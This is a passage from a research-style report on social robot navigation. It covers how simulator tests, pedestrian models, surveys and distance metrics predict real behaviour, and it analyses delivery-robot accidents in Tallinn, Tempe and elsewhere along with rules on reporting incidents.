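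In the video simulator, the robot reaches each commanded speed instantly. On the physical Go2, a program called a velocity smoother limited how quickly the speed could change. A policy that learned to drive quickly towards a gap and stop at the last moment would overshoot on such a robot. Adding the measured delay and braking limits to the simulator would let the policy learn to brake earlier.

### Body shape

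The clearest sign that body shape can affect transfer comes from Vaglio and colleagues' simulated comparison of discs and legs, where the policy trained with discs had far more active collisions. Real pedestrians also carry bags, push prams and use walking frames. *PopNavShift* (2026), which tests navigation programs among simulated populations with different behaviour, notes that its disc-shaped pedestrians leave out the geometry of assistive devices, among other things.

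Shape may also help explain Ratatouille's clips. The corners of a rectangular robot swing outwards when it turns, and the policy receives people's positions but not the outlines of their bodies. The researchers did not test this explanation, and a tracking delay could cause the same kind of contact.

### People who act unlike the model

Pedestrian models can make a robot look safer or more dangerous than it is. Malmir and colleagues examined the moments before their robot's collisions with simulated people. With ten pedestrians in the room, the pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot in 78% of collisions, the robot was in the pedestrian's field of view in 94%, and the robot was moving at less than 0.2 metres per second in 38%. Many of these pedestrians walked into a slow robot that was in view, which attentive people rarely do.

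Malmir and colleagues tested an ordinary safety rule in simulation, making the robot stop whenever its shortest time to collision fell below two seconds. The collision rate rose from 17.4% to 30.9% because the simulated pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. Real people would probably go around it. A developer who trusted the simulator would therefore reject a rule that might well protect people, and a policy trained there may learn to avoid waiting.

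Real pedestrians also pause, and a robot has to judge whether they have stopped for good. *Beyond Isolation* examined such pauses in simulation. Human operators steering the robot waited correctly in 81.8% of these pauses, while the navigation models typically either stopped following the person they were supposed to follow or drove into that person's space.

No single pedestrian model is likely to cover all this behaviour. In *PopNavShift*, changing the pedestrian model left the main pattern of results the same, but some of the navigation programs swapped places in the ranking. A ranking that depends on the model is a poor guide to how the programs will perform among real people, unless someone has checked which model resembles real pedestrians.

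### What a convincing test would contain

A test of transfer should include perhaps ten policies, ranging from poor to good, and run each in a real building and in a simulated copy. Both settings should use the same definitions of collision, closeness and success. The researchers should publish the simulated scores before the physical trial so they can't adjust the simulator to fit the result. They should then report the correlation and the difference between the simulated and real rates.

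Testing poor policies near people is ethically problematic because the robot could injure them. Researchers could reduce the danger by using a light, padded robot at low speed and by counting gaps below 30 centimetres as well as contacts. These near misses are more frequent than contacts, so researchers could compare policies with fewer runs. For the worst policies, dummies on moving platforms could replace people, although a dummy would not step aside as a person might. Policies that pass would then need a longer trial at the speed planned for daily use.

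This longer trial should take place among people who have agreed to take part but do not know when or where the robot will approach. They should include children, older people and wheelchair users, with extra protection where needed. An observer should record every contact, every close pass and every contact prevented by a participant, a safety operator or a collision monitor.

To find out why a robot fails, researchers could replace one part of the system at a time. Motion-capture cameras on the ceiling can replace the robot's own detection and supply people's exact positions. If the failures disappear, the detection was at fault. If they remain, researchers can use virtual pedestrians like those in the TASC test to check whether the motors and software are responsible. Failures that occur only with real people would then suggest a problem with the pedestrian model.

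The researchers should repeat the comparison in a second building without changing the simulator. Settings tuned to one corridor may fit only that corridor's width, lighting and regular visitors, but a hospital or shopping centre would need predictions for a place where nobody has tested the robot.

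## What people say about robots that pass them, and how well metrics predict it

Trials with physical robots usually count arrivals and contacts but don't record the opinions of the people who walked past the robots. Many researchers regard those opinions as the best measure of social navigation. Because opinions are expensive to collect, benchmarks use distances and times instead, and several recent studies have tested how well these measurements match what people say.

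### The dispute over surveys

Francis and colleagues describe ratings from people who experience the robot directly as the gold standard. Only those people know whether it annoyed or frightened them.

Other participants in the symposium behind these guidelines objected that surveys are expensive and hard to do well. Results from small groups vary widely, and other researchers often can't reproduce them. Asking for ratings more often gives more detail but interrupts the encounters being studied.

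Surveys are also unsuitable for versions of a robot that may be unsafe. Researchers usually find out what one part of a system contributes by removing it and testing again. Gong and colleagues' stripped-down version of Falcon, for example, touched people in more than half of its simulated episodes, so it would be irresponsible to send it towards volunteers for a survey.

### A scripted test with a questionnaire

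Pirk, Lee and colleagues, in *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, propose a test that other laboratories can repeat. A person and a robot act out five short encounters. Before each run, the participant learns where to walk, when to start and what the robot should do. Right after the run, the participant rates four or five statements, such as "The robot nearly collided with me", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The protocol reverses the scale for negative statements so that a higher score is always better.

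They first tested an ordinary planner, with ten runs of each encounter at each of two places in their building.

| Encounter | What the robot should do | Average, first place | Average, second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal approach | make way early | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Crossing paths | stop until the person has passed | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Crossing paths with a gesture | go when the person waves it on | 2.6 | 2.1 |
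| Narrow doorway | wait if the person arrives first | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Blind corner | stop and yield | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Some of these averages appear to be wrong. The 1.3 doesn't match the scores for the four individual statements, which average 2.2. For the doorway, Pirk and colleagues also reversed the scale for "It was clear what the robot wanted to do", even though it is a positive statement. Without that reversal, the doorway scores would be 2.6 and 2.4.

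The questionnaire clearly distinguished a better policy from a worse one. In 20 frontal approaches each, the ordinary planner scored 2.2 and a version trained on 300 expert demonstrations of this encounter scored 4.3. The ordinary planner's average for frontal approaches stayed between 2.2 and 2.9 across all experiments, so the gap between the two versions is much larger than the variation between sessions. However, Pirk and colleagues don't mention hiding from participants which version was driving, and knowing this could have influenced the ratings.

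The evidence that the ratings are reliable is weaker. Three participants' scores for the frontal approach averaged 2.5, 2.7 and 2.8, which Pirk and colleagues interpret as good agreement between raters. One participant repeated the encounter 90 times, and their scores averaged 2.5, 2.4 and 2.6 in three sets. But two people can have the same average and still disagree about which runs were good, and three people are too few to show how much opinions vary among the public.

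Each run takes 15 to 45 seconds and answering the questions takes another 20 to 40, so the 100 runs in the table need between one and two and a half hours, plus time to reset the scene. Finding a wide range of participants probably takes more effort than the runs do.

### Checking the questions and the participants

Francis and colleagues recommend testing a questionnaire before relying on it. Repeating it shows whether people give stable answers. Including several questions about the same quality helps to show whether the questions measure what they are supposed to. For this, they suggest Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to k related questions go together:

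α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the individual questions / variance of the total score)

Suppose four questions each have a variance of 1. If the answers are unrelated, the total score has a variance of 4 and α is 0. If people who give a high answer to one question tend to give high answers to the others, the total might have a variance of 10, which makes α 0.8. A question that lowers α may measure something else and could be removed. Alpha doesn't show whether different people agree about the same robot.

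People also answer less carefully when a survey is long, and are less willing to take part when surveys are frequent. Francis and colleagues prefer answer options that respond directly to the question. For example, "How safe was the robot's motion?" could have options ranging from "unsafe" to "safe", plus "not applicable". They also advise balancing the order of the conditions, which can affect ratings. In Neggers and colleagues' passing experiment, average comfort depended on whether the passes became progressively wider or closer.

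The choice of participants can also bias the results. University researchers often recruit students, many of whom study science or engineering and have encountered robots before. Researchers from industry told the symposium that newcomers and robotics researchers rated the same robots differently. They said robotics researchers' ratings also differed from those of operators, who had spent far more hours with the robots.

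Familiarity with a robot can also hide a safety problem. Some symposium participants described robots that had a good record around their development team but collided with visitors. The teams investigated and concluded that the developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robot's way. A survey of those developers would not have revealed the problem either.

### What 85 papers measured

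Few researchers who develop navigation methods survey the people who encounter their robots. *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) analysed 85 papers that proposed a navigation algorithm, found by searching the IEEE Xplore library for papers published between January 2020 and July 2025. Only 16 reported such a survey, and only six of those surveys included another team's algorithm. The other ten covered only the researchers' own system, so their ratings can't show that it was better than an existing one.

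Calculated metrics were much more common, but many had little to do with people's experience. Sixty-six papers used non-social metrics, most often success, travel time, collisions and path length. Forty-six used social metrics, most often the smallest distance to a person, the share of time spent at a proper distance, a penalty for entering personal space, or an estimated risk of collision. About half of the papers that used metrics gave no reason for their choice.

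Fifty-three papers compared their system numerically with somebody else's, and 26 of them claimed to have outperformed every system they tested against. Twenty-two of those 26 used at most two metrics or at most two competing algorithms. Three made claims that didn't follow from their evidence. Another 14 papers claimed better results only on some metrics or in some scenarios.

A system is more likely to rank first on every metric when few metrics are compared. Chhetri and colleagues note that 18 papers acknowledged the difficulty of doing best on every metric, and most of these described a trade-off between efficiency and either comfort or safety. Because there is no agreed way to weigh the metrics, researchers can choose the ones that favour their own system. The review covers only one library, so the exact shares may not hold for the whole field.

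### How metrics compare with ratings from video

A calculated metric can replace a survey only if it rises and falls with people's ratings. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) tested this with overhead videos of robots. Each video came with a description of the robot's task, and people rated how the robot drove on a slider from 0 ("extremely bad") to 1 ("extremely good").

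The table shows how the metrics correlate with people's ratings across 211 drives. The first column gives Pearson's coefficient, which measures how well a straight line describes the relationship. The second gives Spearman's, which compares only the rankings. A negative value means that people tended to give lower ratings when the metric was higher.

| Metric | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.01 | 0.40 |
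| Share of the drive within 0.4 m of a person | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| Share of the drive within 0.6 m | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Share of the drive within 0.8 m | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| SN26, a metric learned from ratings | 0.80 | 0.68 |

None of the hand-written metrics predicts the ratings well. A rank correlation of 0.40 means the smallest distance accounts for about 16% of the variation in how the drives ranked. The same metric's Pearson coefficient is almost zero, which suggests the relationship is not linear. Ten extra centimetres probably matter when a robot is close but not when it is several metres away, as in Neggers and colleagues' comfort curve.

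Time spent within 0.4 metres of a person predicted ratings better than time within 0.8 metres, perhaps because the wider zone includes many passes that didn't bother the raters. This is a reason to doubt that compliance scores with a threshold of a metre or more measure how people judge a robot when they watch it from above.

*Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of real encounters instead of mostly simulated ones. A wheeled robot drove at up to 0.6 metres per second among one to three people in eight scenarios, with three controller settings in each. Seventy people watched overhead animations of the 24 runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly, smooth and foresighted the robot was. Their ratings distinguished the three settings in every scenario.

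The metrics most closely related to the ratings included the average distance to the nearest person, the time spent in Hall's intimate zone and the time taken to reach the goal. Trepella and colleagues counted only rank correlations stronger than 0.4 as meaningful. By that standard, ratings of smoothness were related only to the time taken, not to how much the robot turned.

Trepella and colleagues also sorted the 24 runs into two groups, once by rating and once by all 11 metrics together. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings match, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Here it was −0.04, so the grouping by metrics matched the grouping by ratings no better than chance. They then tried all 2,047 combinations of the metrics, and the best reached 0.54. With so many combinations and only 24 runs, some will match well by luck, so the best combination still needs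 testing on new runs.

The scaling may also have weakened the match between metrics and ratings. Each run's metrics were scored relative to the other runs in the same scenario, but the ratings stayed on a common scale. If people disliked all three runs in a scenario, the run that did best on a metric would still get the top score for it.

Distance metrics also don't show who made room for whom. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (Wenzel and Probst, 2025) used simulation to compare a robot that drove straight at a person, who had to step aside, with one that shared the avoiding. The average clearance was 1.18 metres in the first case and 1.54 metres in the second, and the shortest time to collision was 3.6 and 4.8 seconds. Wenzel and Probst argue that none of these values would have identified the first robot as a problem. Clearance and time to collision were also the same whether the robot or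 the person did all the avoiding. The Responsibility score, which Wenzel and Probst helped to develop, separates these two cases, but the paper does not test whether it matches people's ratings.

### Metrics learned from video ratings

SN26 correlated much more strongly with people's ratings because Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues trained it to predict them. They collected 182 real and 4,245 simulated drives, and made more by removing walls from the scenes. Forty-nine people rated the drives, but the researchers kept only the ratings from the 22 people who answered all the control questions and whose ratings were consistent enough with each other and with the group's. This left 4,402 rated drives.

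The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes a drive one time step at a time and keeps a running memory of it. Its inputs include the robot's position and speed, distances to people and objects, collisions, and whether the robot reached its goal. A language model also converts the task description into ten numbers between 0 and 100, such as how urgent the task is and how far it would justify bumping into somebody. The network uses all of this to calculate one score for the drive.

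On new drives, SN26 was off by an average of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the control videos, which many people had rated, it came within 0.05 of the average rating. Much of the error on new drives therefore probably comes from differences between individual raters, which no single score could predict.

The filtering makes the task easier, because it removes people whose opinions differ strongly from the group's. But raters needed only 0.1 for consistency with their own earlier answers and 0.2 for agreement with the group, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues kept the consistency minimum low because only five questions were repeated, so one changed answer could have a large effect. They split the data by drive instead of by rater, so the test doesn't show how well SN26 predicts the opinions of new people.

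The model's most useful inputs were collisions, intrusions on personal space and reaching the goal. Leaving out any one of these groups raised the average error to about 0.19, while leaving out the task's urgency and preferred speed raised it only to 0.162. In separate examples, however, the model scored faster driving higher and penalised close passes less when the robot was fetching a fire extinguisher. All the drives took place in rooms six to ten metres on each side, with the robot travelling to a goal. Covering pavements, long corridors or robots that follow a person would require new ratings.

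### Ratings from people who met the robot

An outside observer may not notice what matters to the person a robot passes. In one of the blind-corner runs by Pirk and colleagues, the robot drove onto the participant's foot. The researchers report that an outside observer would hardly notice the contact, but the participant strongly agreed that the robot had nearly collided with them head-on.

In Jafari and colleagues' hallway experiment, where people shared a space with the robot, comfort correlated only weakly with the shortest distance (0.22) and the shortest time to collision (0.27). The rank correlations from the videos were higher, but the videos included collisions and very poor driving, and a wide range of behaviour makes a correlation stronger. The difference therefore doesn't prove that metrics work less well for people who are present. Among robots that all drive reasonably well,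 distance may predict ratings poorly in either setting.

*Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether outsiders can guess a participant's opinion of a robot. Sixty people in virtual reality headsets followed a robot guide through a warehouse. The robot sometimes spun on the spot or went the wrong way. At intervals, the participants rated from 1 to 5 how competent the robot was, how surprising it was and how clear its intentions were.

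Other people then watched animated plots of 120 eight-second stretches and tried to predict the followers' ratings. They guessed the exact competence score 40% of the time, about twice as often as random guessing would, and were wrong by one point on average. Adding an animation of the follower's face raised this only to 42%. A machine learning model was right 52% of the time. Real video might have helped the observers more than simple plots did, but the result is a reason not to treat an observer's rating as the participant's own.

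Later work with the same data set an easier task, predicting only whether a rating was high (4 or 5) or not. The usual score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of predicted high ratings that really were high, and recall is the share of the high ratings that the model found. Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, reached 0.78 for competence and 0.75 for clear intentions. Tsoi, Munje and colleagues (2026), in *STARS*, trained a network to summarise how the robot and the people moved relative to each other, then used a simple formula to predict the ratings from the summary. Their better version reached 0.80 for competence, 0.74 for surprise and 0.73 for intentions.

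These scores are less impressive than they sound, because a program that always predicted "high" would score 0.67 if half of the ratings were high. An ordinary neural network also matched the 0.80 for competence in Tsoi and colleagues' comparison. A shortage of ratings may be limiting the models, since the 2,964 examples in this dataset took months to collect.

A model can also predict ratings well without capturing what causes them. In an example from Diehl and colleagues, a person stands close to a robot because they consider it competent. A model might learn that closeness is associated with high ratings, but moving the robot closer would not necessarily make it seem more competent. Their model instead uses a diagram of assumed causes and effects, in which the robot's movement affects the rating and the rating affects how the person moves. They used it to find better movements for poorly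 rated situations, and in an online study these movements raised perceived competence by 83%.

Diehl and colleagues left the other pedestrians and the map of obstacles out of the model to keep it simple. The model therefore can't be used to check whether a movement that looks competent to the follower would bring the robot too close to a bystander.

*Perceived Appropriateness* (Zhou, 2025) used real robots in narrow spaces and tried to detect whether the people nearby thought the robot was behaving appropriately. Accuracy was 63% using movement alone and 68% when software estimates of emotion and attention were added. It reached 79% when participants reported their own emotion and attention, but a robot in a corridor would not have those reports.

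Researchers can also observe how a robot affects people without asking them anything. *A Study in Zucker* (Day and Karamouzas, 2023) proposes comparing how well people do a task with and without the robot in the room. This could reveal delays and detours that people don't mention in a questionnaire, but it would miss a fright that didn't slow anyone down.

### Feeling safe and being safe

Some surveys include direct questions about safety. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), participants watched ten clips of about ten seconds each and rated how much they would trust the robot to move safely around people. These ratings matter because people may avoid or refuse a robot they don't trust. But people can't tell from watching a smooth pass how much distance the robot needs to stop, or how often its sensors miss a child. Two robots that follow the same path at the same speed could get the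 same rating even if only one has working emergency brakes.

People may also feel more threatened by a light, padded robot that comes too close than by a heavy one that keeps its distance, although the heavy one could do far more damage if it failed.

Surveys, like short trials of physical robots, are usually too small to detect rare collisions. Even if a collision occurs, it hardly changes the average rating. If a participant gives a score of 1 instead of 4 after being hit, the average of 100 ratings falls by 0.03 points, which is less than the differences between Pirk and colleagues' three sets of runs with the same person. Researchers should therefore publish the full distribution of ratings, so that readers can see a single very low score.

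## Robots in public use: observations and accident reports

In public, robots meet people who have never seen them before, and this alone can change the collision rate. It may explain why the robots mentioned by Francis and colleagues hit visitors after a good record around their developers. Suppose a robot fails to resolve 5% of its conflicts with people. If developers step aside in 99 out of 100 of these cases, 0.05% of all conflicts end in contact. If visitors step aside in 80 out of 100, the share is 1%, which is twenty times as high even though the robot behaves the same way.

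A company could check for this before a launch by inviting newcomers and recording who makes room for whom, for instance with Probst and colleagues' Responsibility score.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) predicts that accidents with robots in public places will not be rare. Operators of industrial robots are trained and follow strict safety rules, in a workplace laid out to suit the machine. Passers-by have no such training, and some are small children or frail adults.

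### The red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that a bus driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company put the number of injured at up to nine. *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) describes footage from a camera on the bus, which recorded the bus colliding with the robot and pushing it across the road. Starship Technologies developed and operated the robot, which was making deliveries for Bolt.

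The two sides disagree about what the robot did next. Loštšin (2026) reported for the Estonian broadcaster ERR, in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, that the robot left before the police arrived. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, quotes a transport company official who told ERR, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way."

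Starship denies that the robot fled the scene. The company says the robot's data show that it moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes, according to an entry in a public register of robot incidents, The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's chief operating officer, gives a slightly different account in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026). He says the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes and then contacted its support team to get it off the road. Either account could be true even if the robot had gone by the time the police came. Andrei Novikov, a board member of the transport company, said the police would have to establish what happened, and the reports up to early November contain no finding.

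Aaviksoo blamed the poor evening light and an illuminated advertisement behind the traffic light. The pedestrian and vehicle signals also lined up from the robot's position, which made them harder to tell apart. He also said a light sensor had not worked properly. Starship rerouted its robots to avoid the junction while it investigated. This is the company's own account, and nobody independent has confirmed it.

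The robot touched no pedestrian, so the incident would not have counted towards a human collision rate. Social-HM3D and the TASC simulator contain people, walls and a goal, but no traffic lights or buses. Adding buses and counting contact with them would not fully solve the problem, because the passengers could still have fallen if the driver had stopped ten centimetres short of the robot, with no contact to count.

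Francis and colleagues' safety principle does cover this harm, because it includes not behaving in a way that leads people to injure themselves. A simulator could measure part of it by recording how hard a robot forces others to brake. A vehicle travelling at speed v that has to stop within a distance d must slow down at a rate of at least

a = v² / 2d

A bus travelling at 30 kilometres per hour (8.3 metres per second) needs to brake at 1.7 metres per second squared to stop before reaching the robot if it appears 20 metres ahead, and at twice that rate if it appears 10 metres ahead. These figures are only illustrative because the reports do not give the Tallinn bus's speed.

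The opposite happened in an earlier accident in the same city, in April 2020, when a delivery robot ran into the wheel of a turning bus and nobody was injured. A simulator that counted contacts with vehicles would score the two accidents the same.

### The reversing robot in Arizona

On the morning of 22 September 2023, Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University in Tempe, let a Starship robot pass and then walked behind it. The robot reversed and knocked her down. University police officer Van Buhler (2023) found her on the ground with lower back pain and a fresh cut about four inches long near her elbow.

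Two security cameras recorded the accident. Jeffrey Nix, a police analyst who watched the footage, wrote that the robot reversed when Perez was almost completely behind it. It then drove forward several feet and reversed towards her again while she lay on the ground, but stopped before reaching her. The full headline of *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) nevertheless describes the robot as "repeatedly striking" her. Van Buhler's reference to the robot changing direction "the second time when it struck Perez" could also suggest a second blow. But the robot had already backed up once before the accident, as a car tried to enter the garage, so he may have meant the reversal that knocked her down.

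Van Buhler saw no car or other obstacle in front of the robot at that moment. The robot's records might explain why it reversed. A Starship employee told him that footage would be available about 24 hours after the robots returned to their dock. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that Starship provided the footage, but the released police report still lists it as pending.

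The police recorded no crime. The accident became widely known only a year later, when 404 Media obtained the police report through a public records request and published *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*.

Perez has since sued Starship for product liability and negligence in Maricopa County Superior Court. She alleges that the robot's software and sensors were defective and that the company used the campus as a testing ground, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). Her lawyers say she fractured her spine and has a lifelong impairment. Starship attributes her injuries to her own negligence, earlier injuries and a third party, and says she has to prove any breach of duty. There is no ruling in the reports from July 2026. The footage supports her account of the fall, but the defect, the negligence and the extent of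 her injuries remain allegations.

It is unclear whether software or a person was driving the robot. Arizona law requires an agent who monitors the robot and can take control of it. Perez is also suing an unnamed remote operator, who she says either failed to step in or steered the robot backwards into her.

Most simulators would count this collision if their robot can reverse. The TASC robot can't, so this could never happen in its training. Under Vaglio and colleagues' rules, the collision would count as passive because Perez was behind the robot, so it would reduce the robot's training reward only slightly.

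A simulator that ends the episode at first contact would also miss both the fall and the second reversal.

### Other collisions on pavements

In April 2026, a delivery robot bumped into a 25-year-old woman from behind at a street corner in Philadelphia. She told reporters that she kicked it and that it came at her once or twice more (*An Uber delivery bot bumped into her*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). She was left with a scratch. Avride, the robot's maker, said the robot made "minor contact" while completing a turn it had already begun, and that the company had taken steps to make such contact less likely. The robot weighs about 150 pounds (68 kilograms), slightly more than the empty robot in the crash tests.

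In both Philadelphia and Tempe, the person had little chance to avoid the robot. Pirk and colleagues' five scripted encounters do not include a robot approaching someone from behind or reversing towards them. A trial could add both encounters, using a dummy in place of the person.

Cyclists are also at risk. In October 2025, an Uber Eats robot and a cyclist collided in a bike lane in Jersey City, leaving the cyclist with a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to the NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center. Cyclists move several times faster than the simulated pedestrians in most benchmarks, so a robot has to react to them when they are much farther away. A robot that needs three seconds to clear a lane must start moving when a pedestrian walking at 1.3 metres per second is about four metres away, or when a cyclist riding at five metres per second is 15 metres away.

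A man in Austin is suing Avride, alleging that one of its robots failed to give way to him and entered a junction at an unsafe time. Both sides want a jury trial, according to the local radio station US 105.

In 2016, a security robot five feet tall and weighing 300 pounds (136 kilograms) reportedly knocked down a toddler in a Californian shopping centre (Farber, 2016, *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*).

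OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes robots shattering glass panels in Chicago and Valence without injuring anyone. A human collision rate would exclude these crashes, but a count of contacts with static obstacles, like the one in VLN-SAFE, would include them if the simulator modelled the glass.

### Robots that get in the way

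A robot can also cause trouble by stopping. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions blocked entrances among the known problems with delivery robots. A robot 60 centimetres wide that stops in the middle of a 1.5-metre-wide pavement would leave 45 centimetres on each side. Many people can get through that gap by turning sideways, but a person in a wheelchair can't. If the robot stops on a dropped kerb, a wheelchair user may have to wait in the road.

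A blind pedestrian may not detect a silent, stationary robot until their cane or shin hits it. A simulator that attributes collisions to the robot only when it is moving would attribute this one to the pedestrian.

Obstructing people may not lower a robot's benchmark score much, because stopping is usually the safer choice in a simulator. To measure obstruction, researchers could send simulated wheelchairs of realistic width along the same route with and without the robot, then report how many get through and how much longer they take. They would also need to observe real wheelchair users and blind pedestrians, because a simulation can show whether a wheelchair fits through a gap but not whether its user would dare to go through it.

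### From accidents to a rate

To calculate an accident rate, we need to know how much the robots travel. Starship's 2,700 robots together make 100,000 road crossings a day, according to Estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. At that volume, even very rare mistakes happen often. The table shows how often a mistake would occur at three assumed rates. Its last column uses the rule of three to show how long the fleet would have to operate without a mistake before we could be 95% sure that the true rate was no higher than the assumed rate.

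| Assumed rate of dangerous crossings | How often one would occur | Operation without one needed to show a rate this low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | once a day | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 million | every 10 days | 30 days |
| 1 in 10 million | every 100 days | 300 days |

A large operator can therefore gather as much data in a month as researchers could in decades of small trials. But it would have to detect and count every dangerous crossing, including those in which a driver braked in time and nobody complained. The Tallinn accident alone can't provide a rate, because news reports don't show how many other robots crossed on red or how many passengers fell in incidents that reporters never heard about.

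A fleet-wide average can also hide a dangerous place. If robots used one junction ten times a day after dark and misread its signal once in fifty crossings, they would cross on red there about every five days. These mistakes would add only two per million to the fleet-wide rate. If Aaviksoo's explanation is right, the problem in Tallinn depended on one junction's signals, advertisement and evening light, so operators should publish figures by place and time of day as well as totals.

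For most other robots, the distance travelled is unknown too. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = contacts per kilometre × kilometres travelled × share of contacts reported

Ten reports from a million kilometres mean ten contacts if people report every contact, but a hundred if they report one in ten. The share of contacts that people report may well be low. A woman in Philadelphia needed about ten phone calls and half a day to report a bump, and she doubted that many others would do the same.

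Her case was the first that Pennsylvania's transport department had officially recorded, but Avride had only introduced its robots in Philadelphia in March. In Chicago, a residents' petition against pavement robots has collected more than 1,000 entries in its "incidents" field. This doesn't show that Chicago's robots are more dangerous, because the petition invites complaints from opponents of the robots, and the two cities' fleets and their time on the streets differ. Avride told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it has no public data on incidents or complaints in the cities where it operates.

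Public databases collect cases but can't make up for missing reports. *Incident 813*, the AI Incident Database's entry for Perez's accident, dates it 19 September 2024, the day 404 Media published its article. The entry's description correctly places the accident in September 2023, so a yearly count based on the date field would put it in the wrong year. Several news articles about an accident may also rely on one source. The Daily Baltic and Wilkins both rely on ERR for the Tallinn accident, so their agreement adds little evidence.

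Accident reports are better at revealing kinds of failure. An illuminated advertisement behind a traffic light, a person walking close behind a robot that reverses, and passengers standing in a bus are easy to leave out of a simulator. One well-documented case of any of these is enough to show that developers should test for it.

### Who has to report a collision

In the United States, whether operators must report incidents depends on the state. Pennsylvania requires them to report to its transport department within 24 hours, and Avride did so after the bump in Philadelphia. The department can suspend an operator that fails to report, and it can revoke an operator's authorisation if its robots can't operate safely.

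A Washington State law requires operators to report any incident that causes personal injury, or property damage above a set amount, within 48 hours. Operators would have to report an accident like the one in Tallinn because passengers were hurt, even if the robot touched nobody, but not a bump that hurt no one and damaged nothing. The reports go to the local police, so a statewide total would require collecting them from every force.

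Other rules cover how the robots operate. Maryland's 2021 law requires insurance, an emergency response plan and 30 days' notice, according to the Maryland Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices*. The West Virginia Legislature requires insurance and monitoring by an operator, and doesn't let local authorities restrict the robots' hours or zones. It allows robots to travel on pavements at up to 12 miles per hour (5.4 metres per second), well above the highest speed in the crash tests with dummies. These requirements may prevent accidents, but they don't show how many happen.

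There is no clear federal system to fill the gap. The Consumer Product Safety Commission referred The Philadelphia Inquirer to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which replied that a slow robot travelling mostly on pavements is not a motor vehicle under its law and pointed to state and local authorities. The *Automated Delivery Vehicles and Devices Whitepaper*, from the association of North American motor vehicle administrators (AAMVA), also states that such robots are not motor vehicles under that law. The *Personal Delivery Device White Paper*, from Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT), adds that the robots rarely have to pass the rigorous safety and crash tests that self-driving vehicles undergo.

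In Estonia, the Tallinn transport company said that leaving the scene of an accident without meeting a participant's legal obligations may be an offence. These obligations do not provide a public record of how often robots have accidents.

A useful reporting rule would cover any contact with a robot, even if no one is hurt, as well as injuries that occur without contact. It would also require each operator to report the distance travelled, the number of road crossings and the number of times a person took control remotely. With these figures, a city could compare operators and see whether a software change made the robots safer.

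### Whether simulation was to blame

The published accounts of these accidents don't explain how the robots learned to drive, how much of their software used machine learning, or whether developers tested it in simulation. Starship says it uses data from about 200 million real crossings to train and improve its AI models, so its robots do not learn from simulation alone. The accidents in Tallinn and Tempe therefore can't count as failures of sim-to-real transfer. A faulty sensor, a hand-written rule or a remote operator could have caused either.

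To find the cause, investigators would need the robot's sensor recordings, its commands, the software version and a record of any human control. They could then run the same software in a reconstruction of the scene. In the Tallinn case, they could switch off the advertisement and see whether the robot still misread the signal. In the Tempe case, they could remove Perez and see whether the robot still reversed.

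The Tallinn test would require a simulator that reproduces what the robot's cameras see, which TASC's does not.
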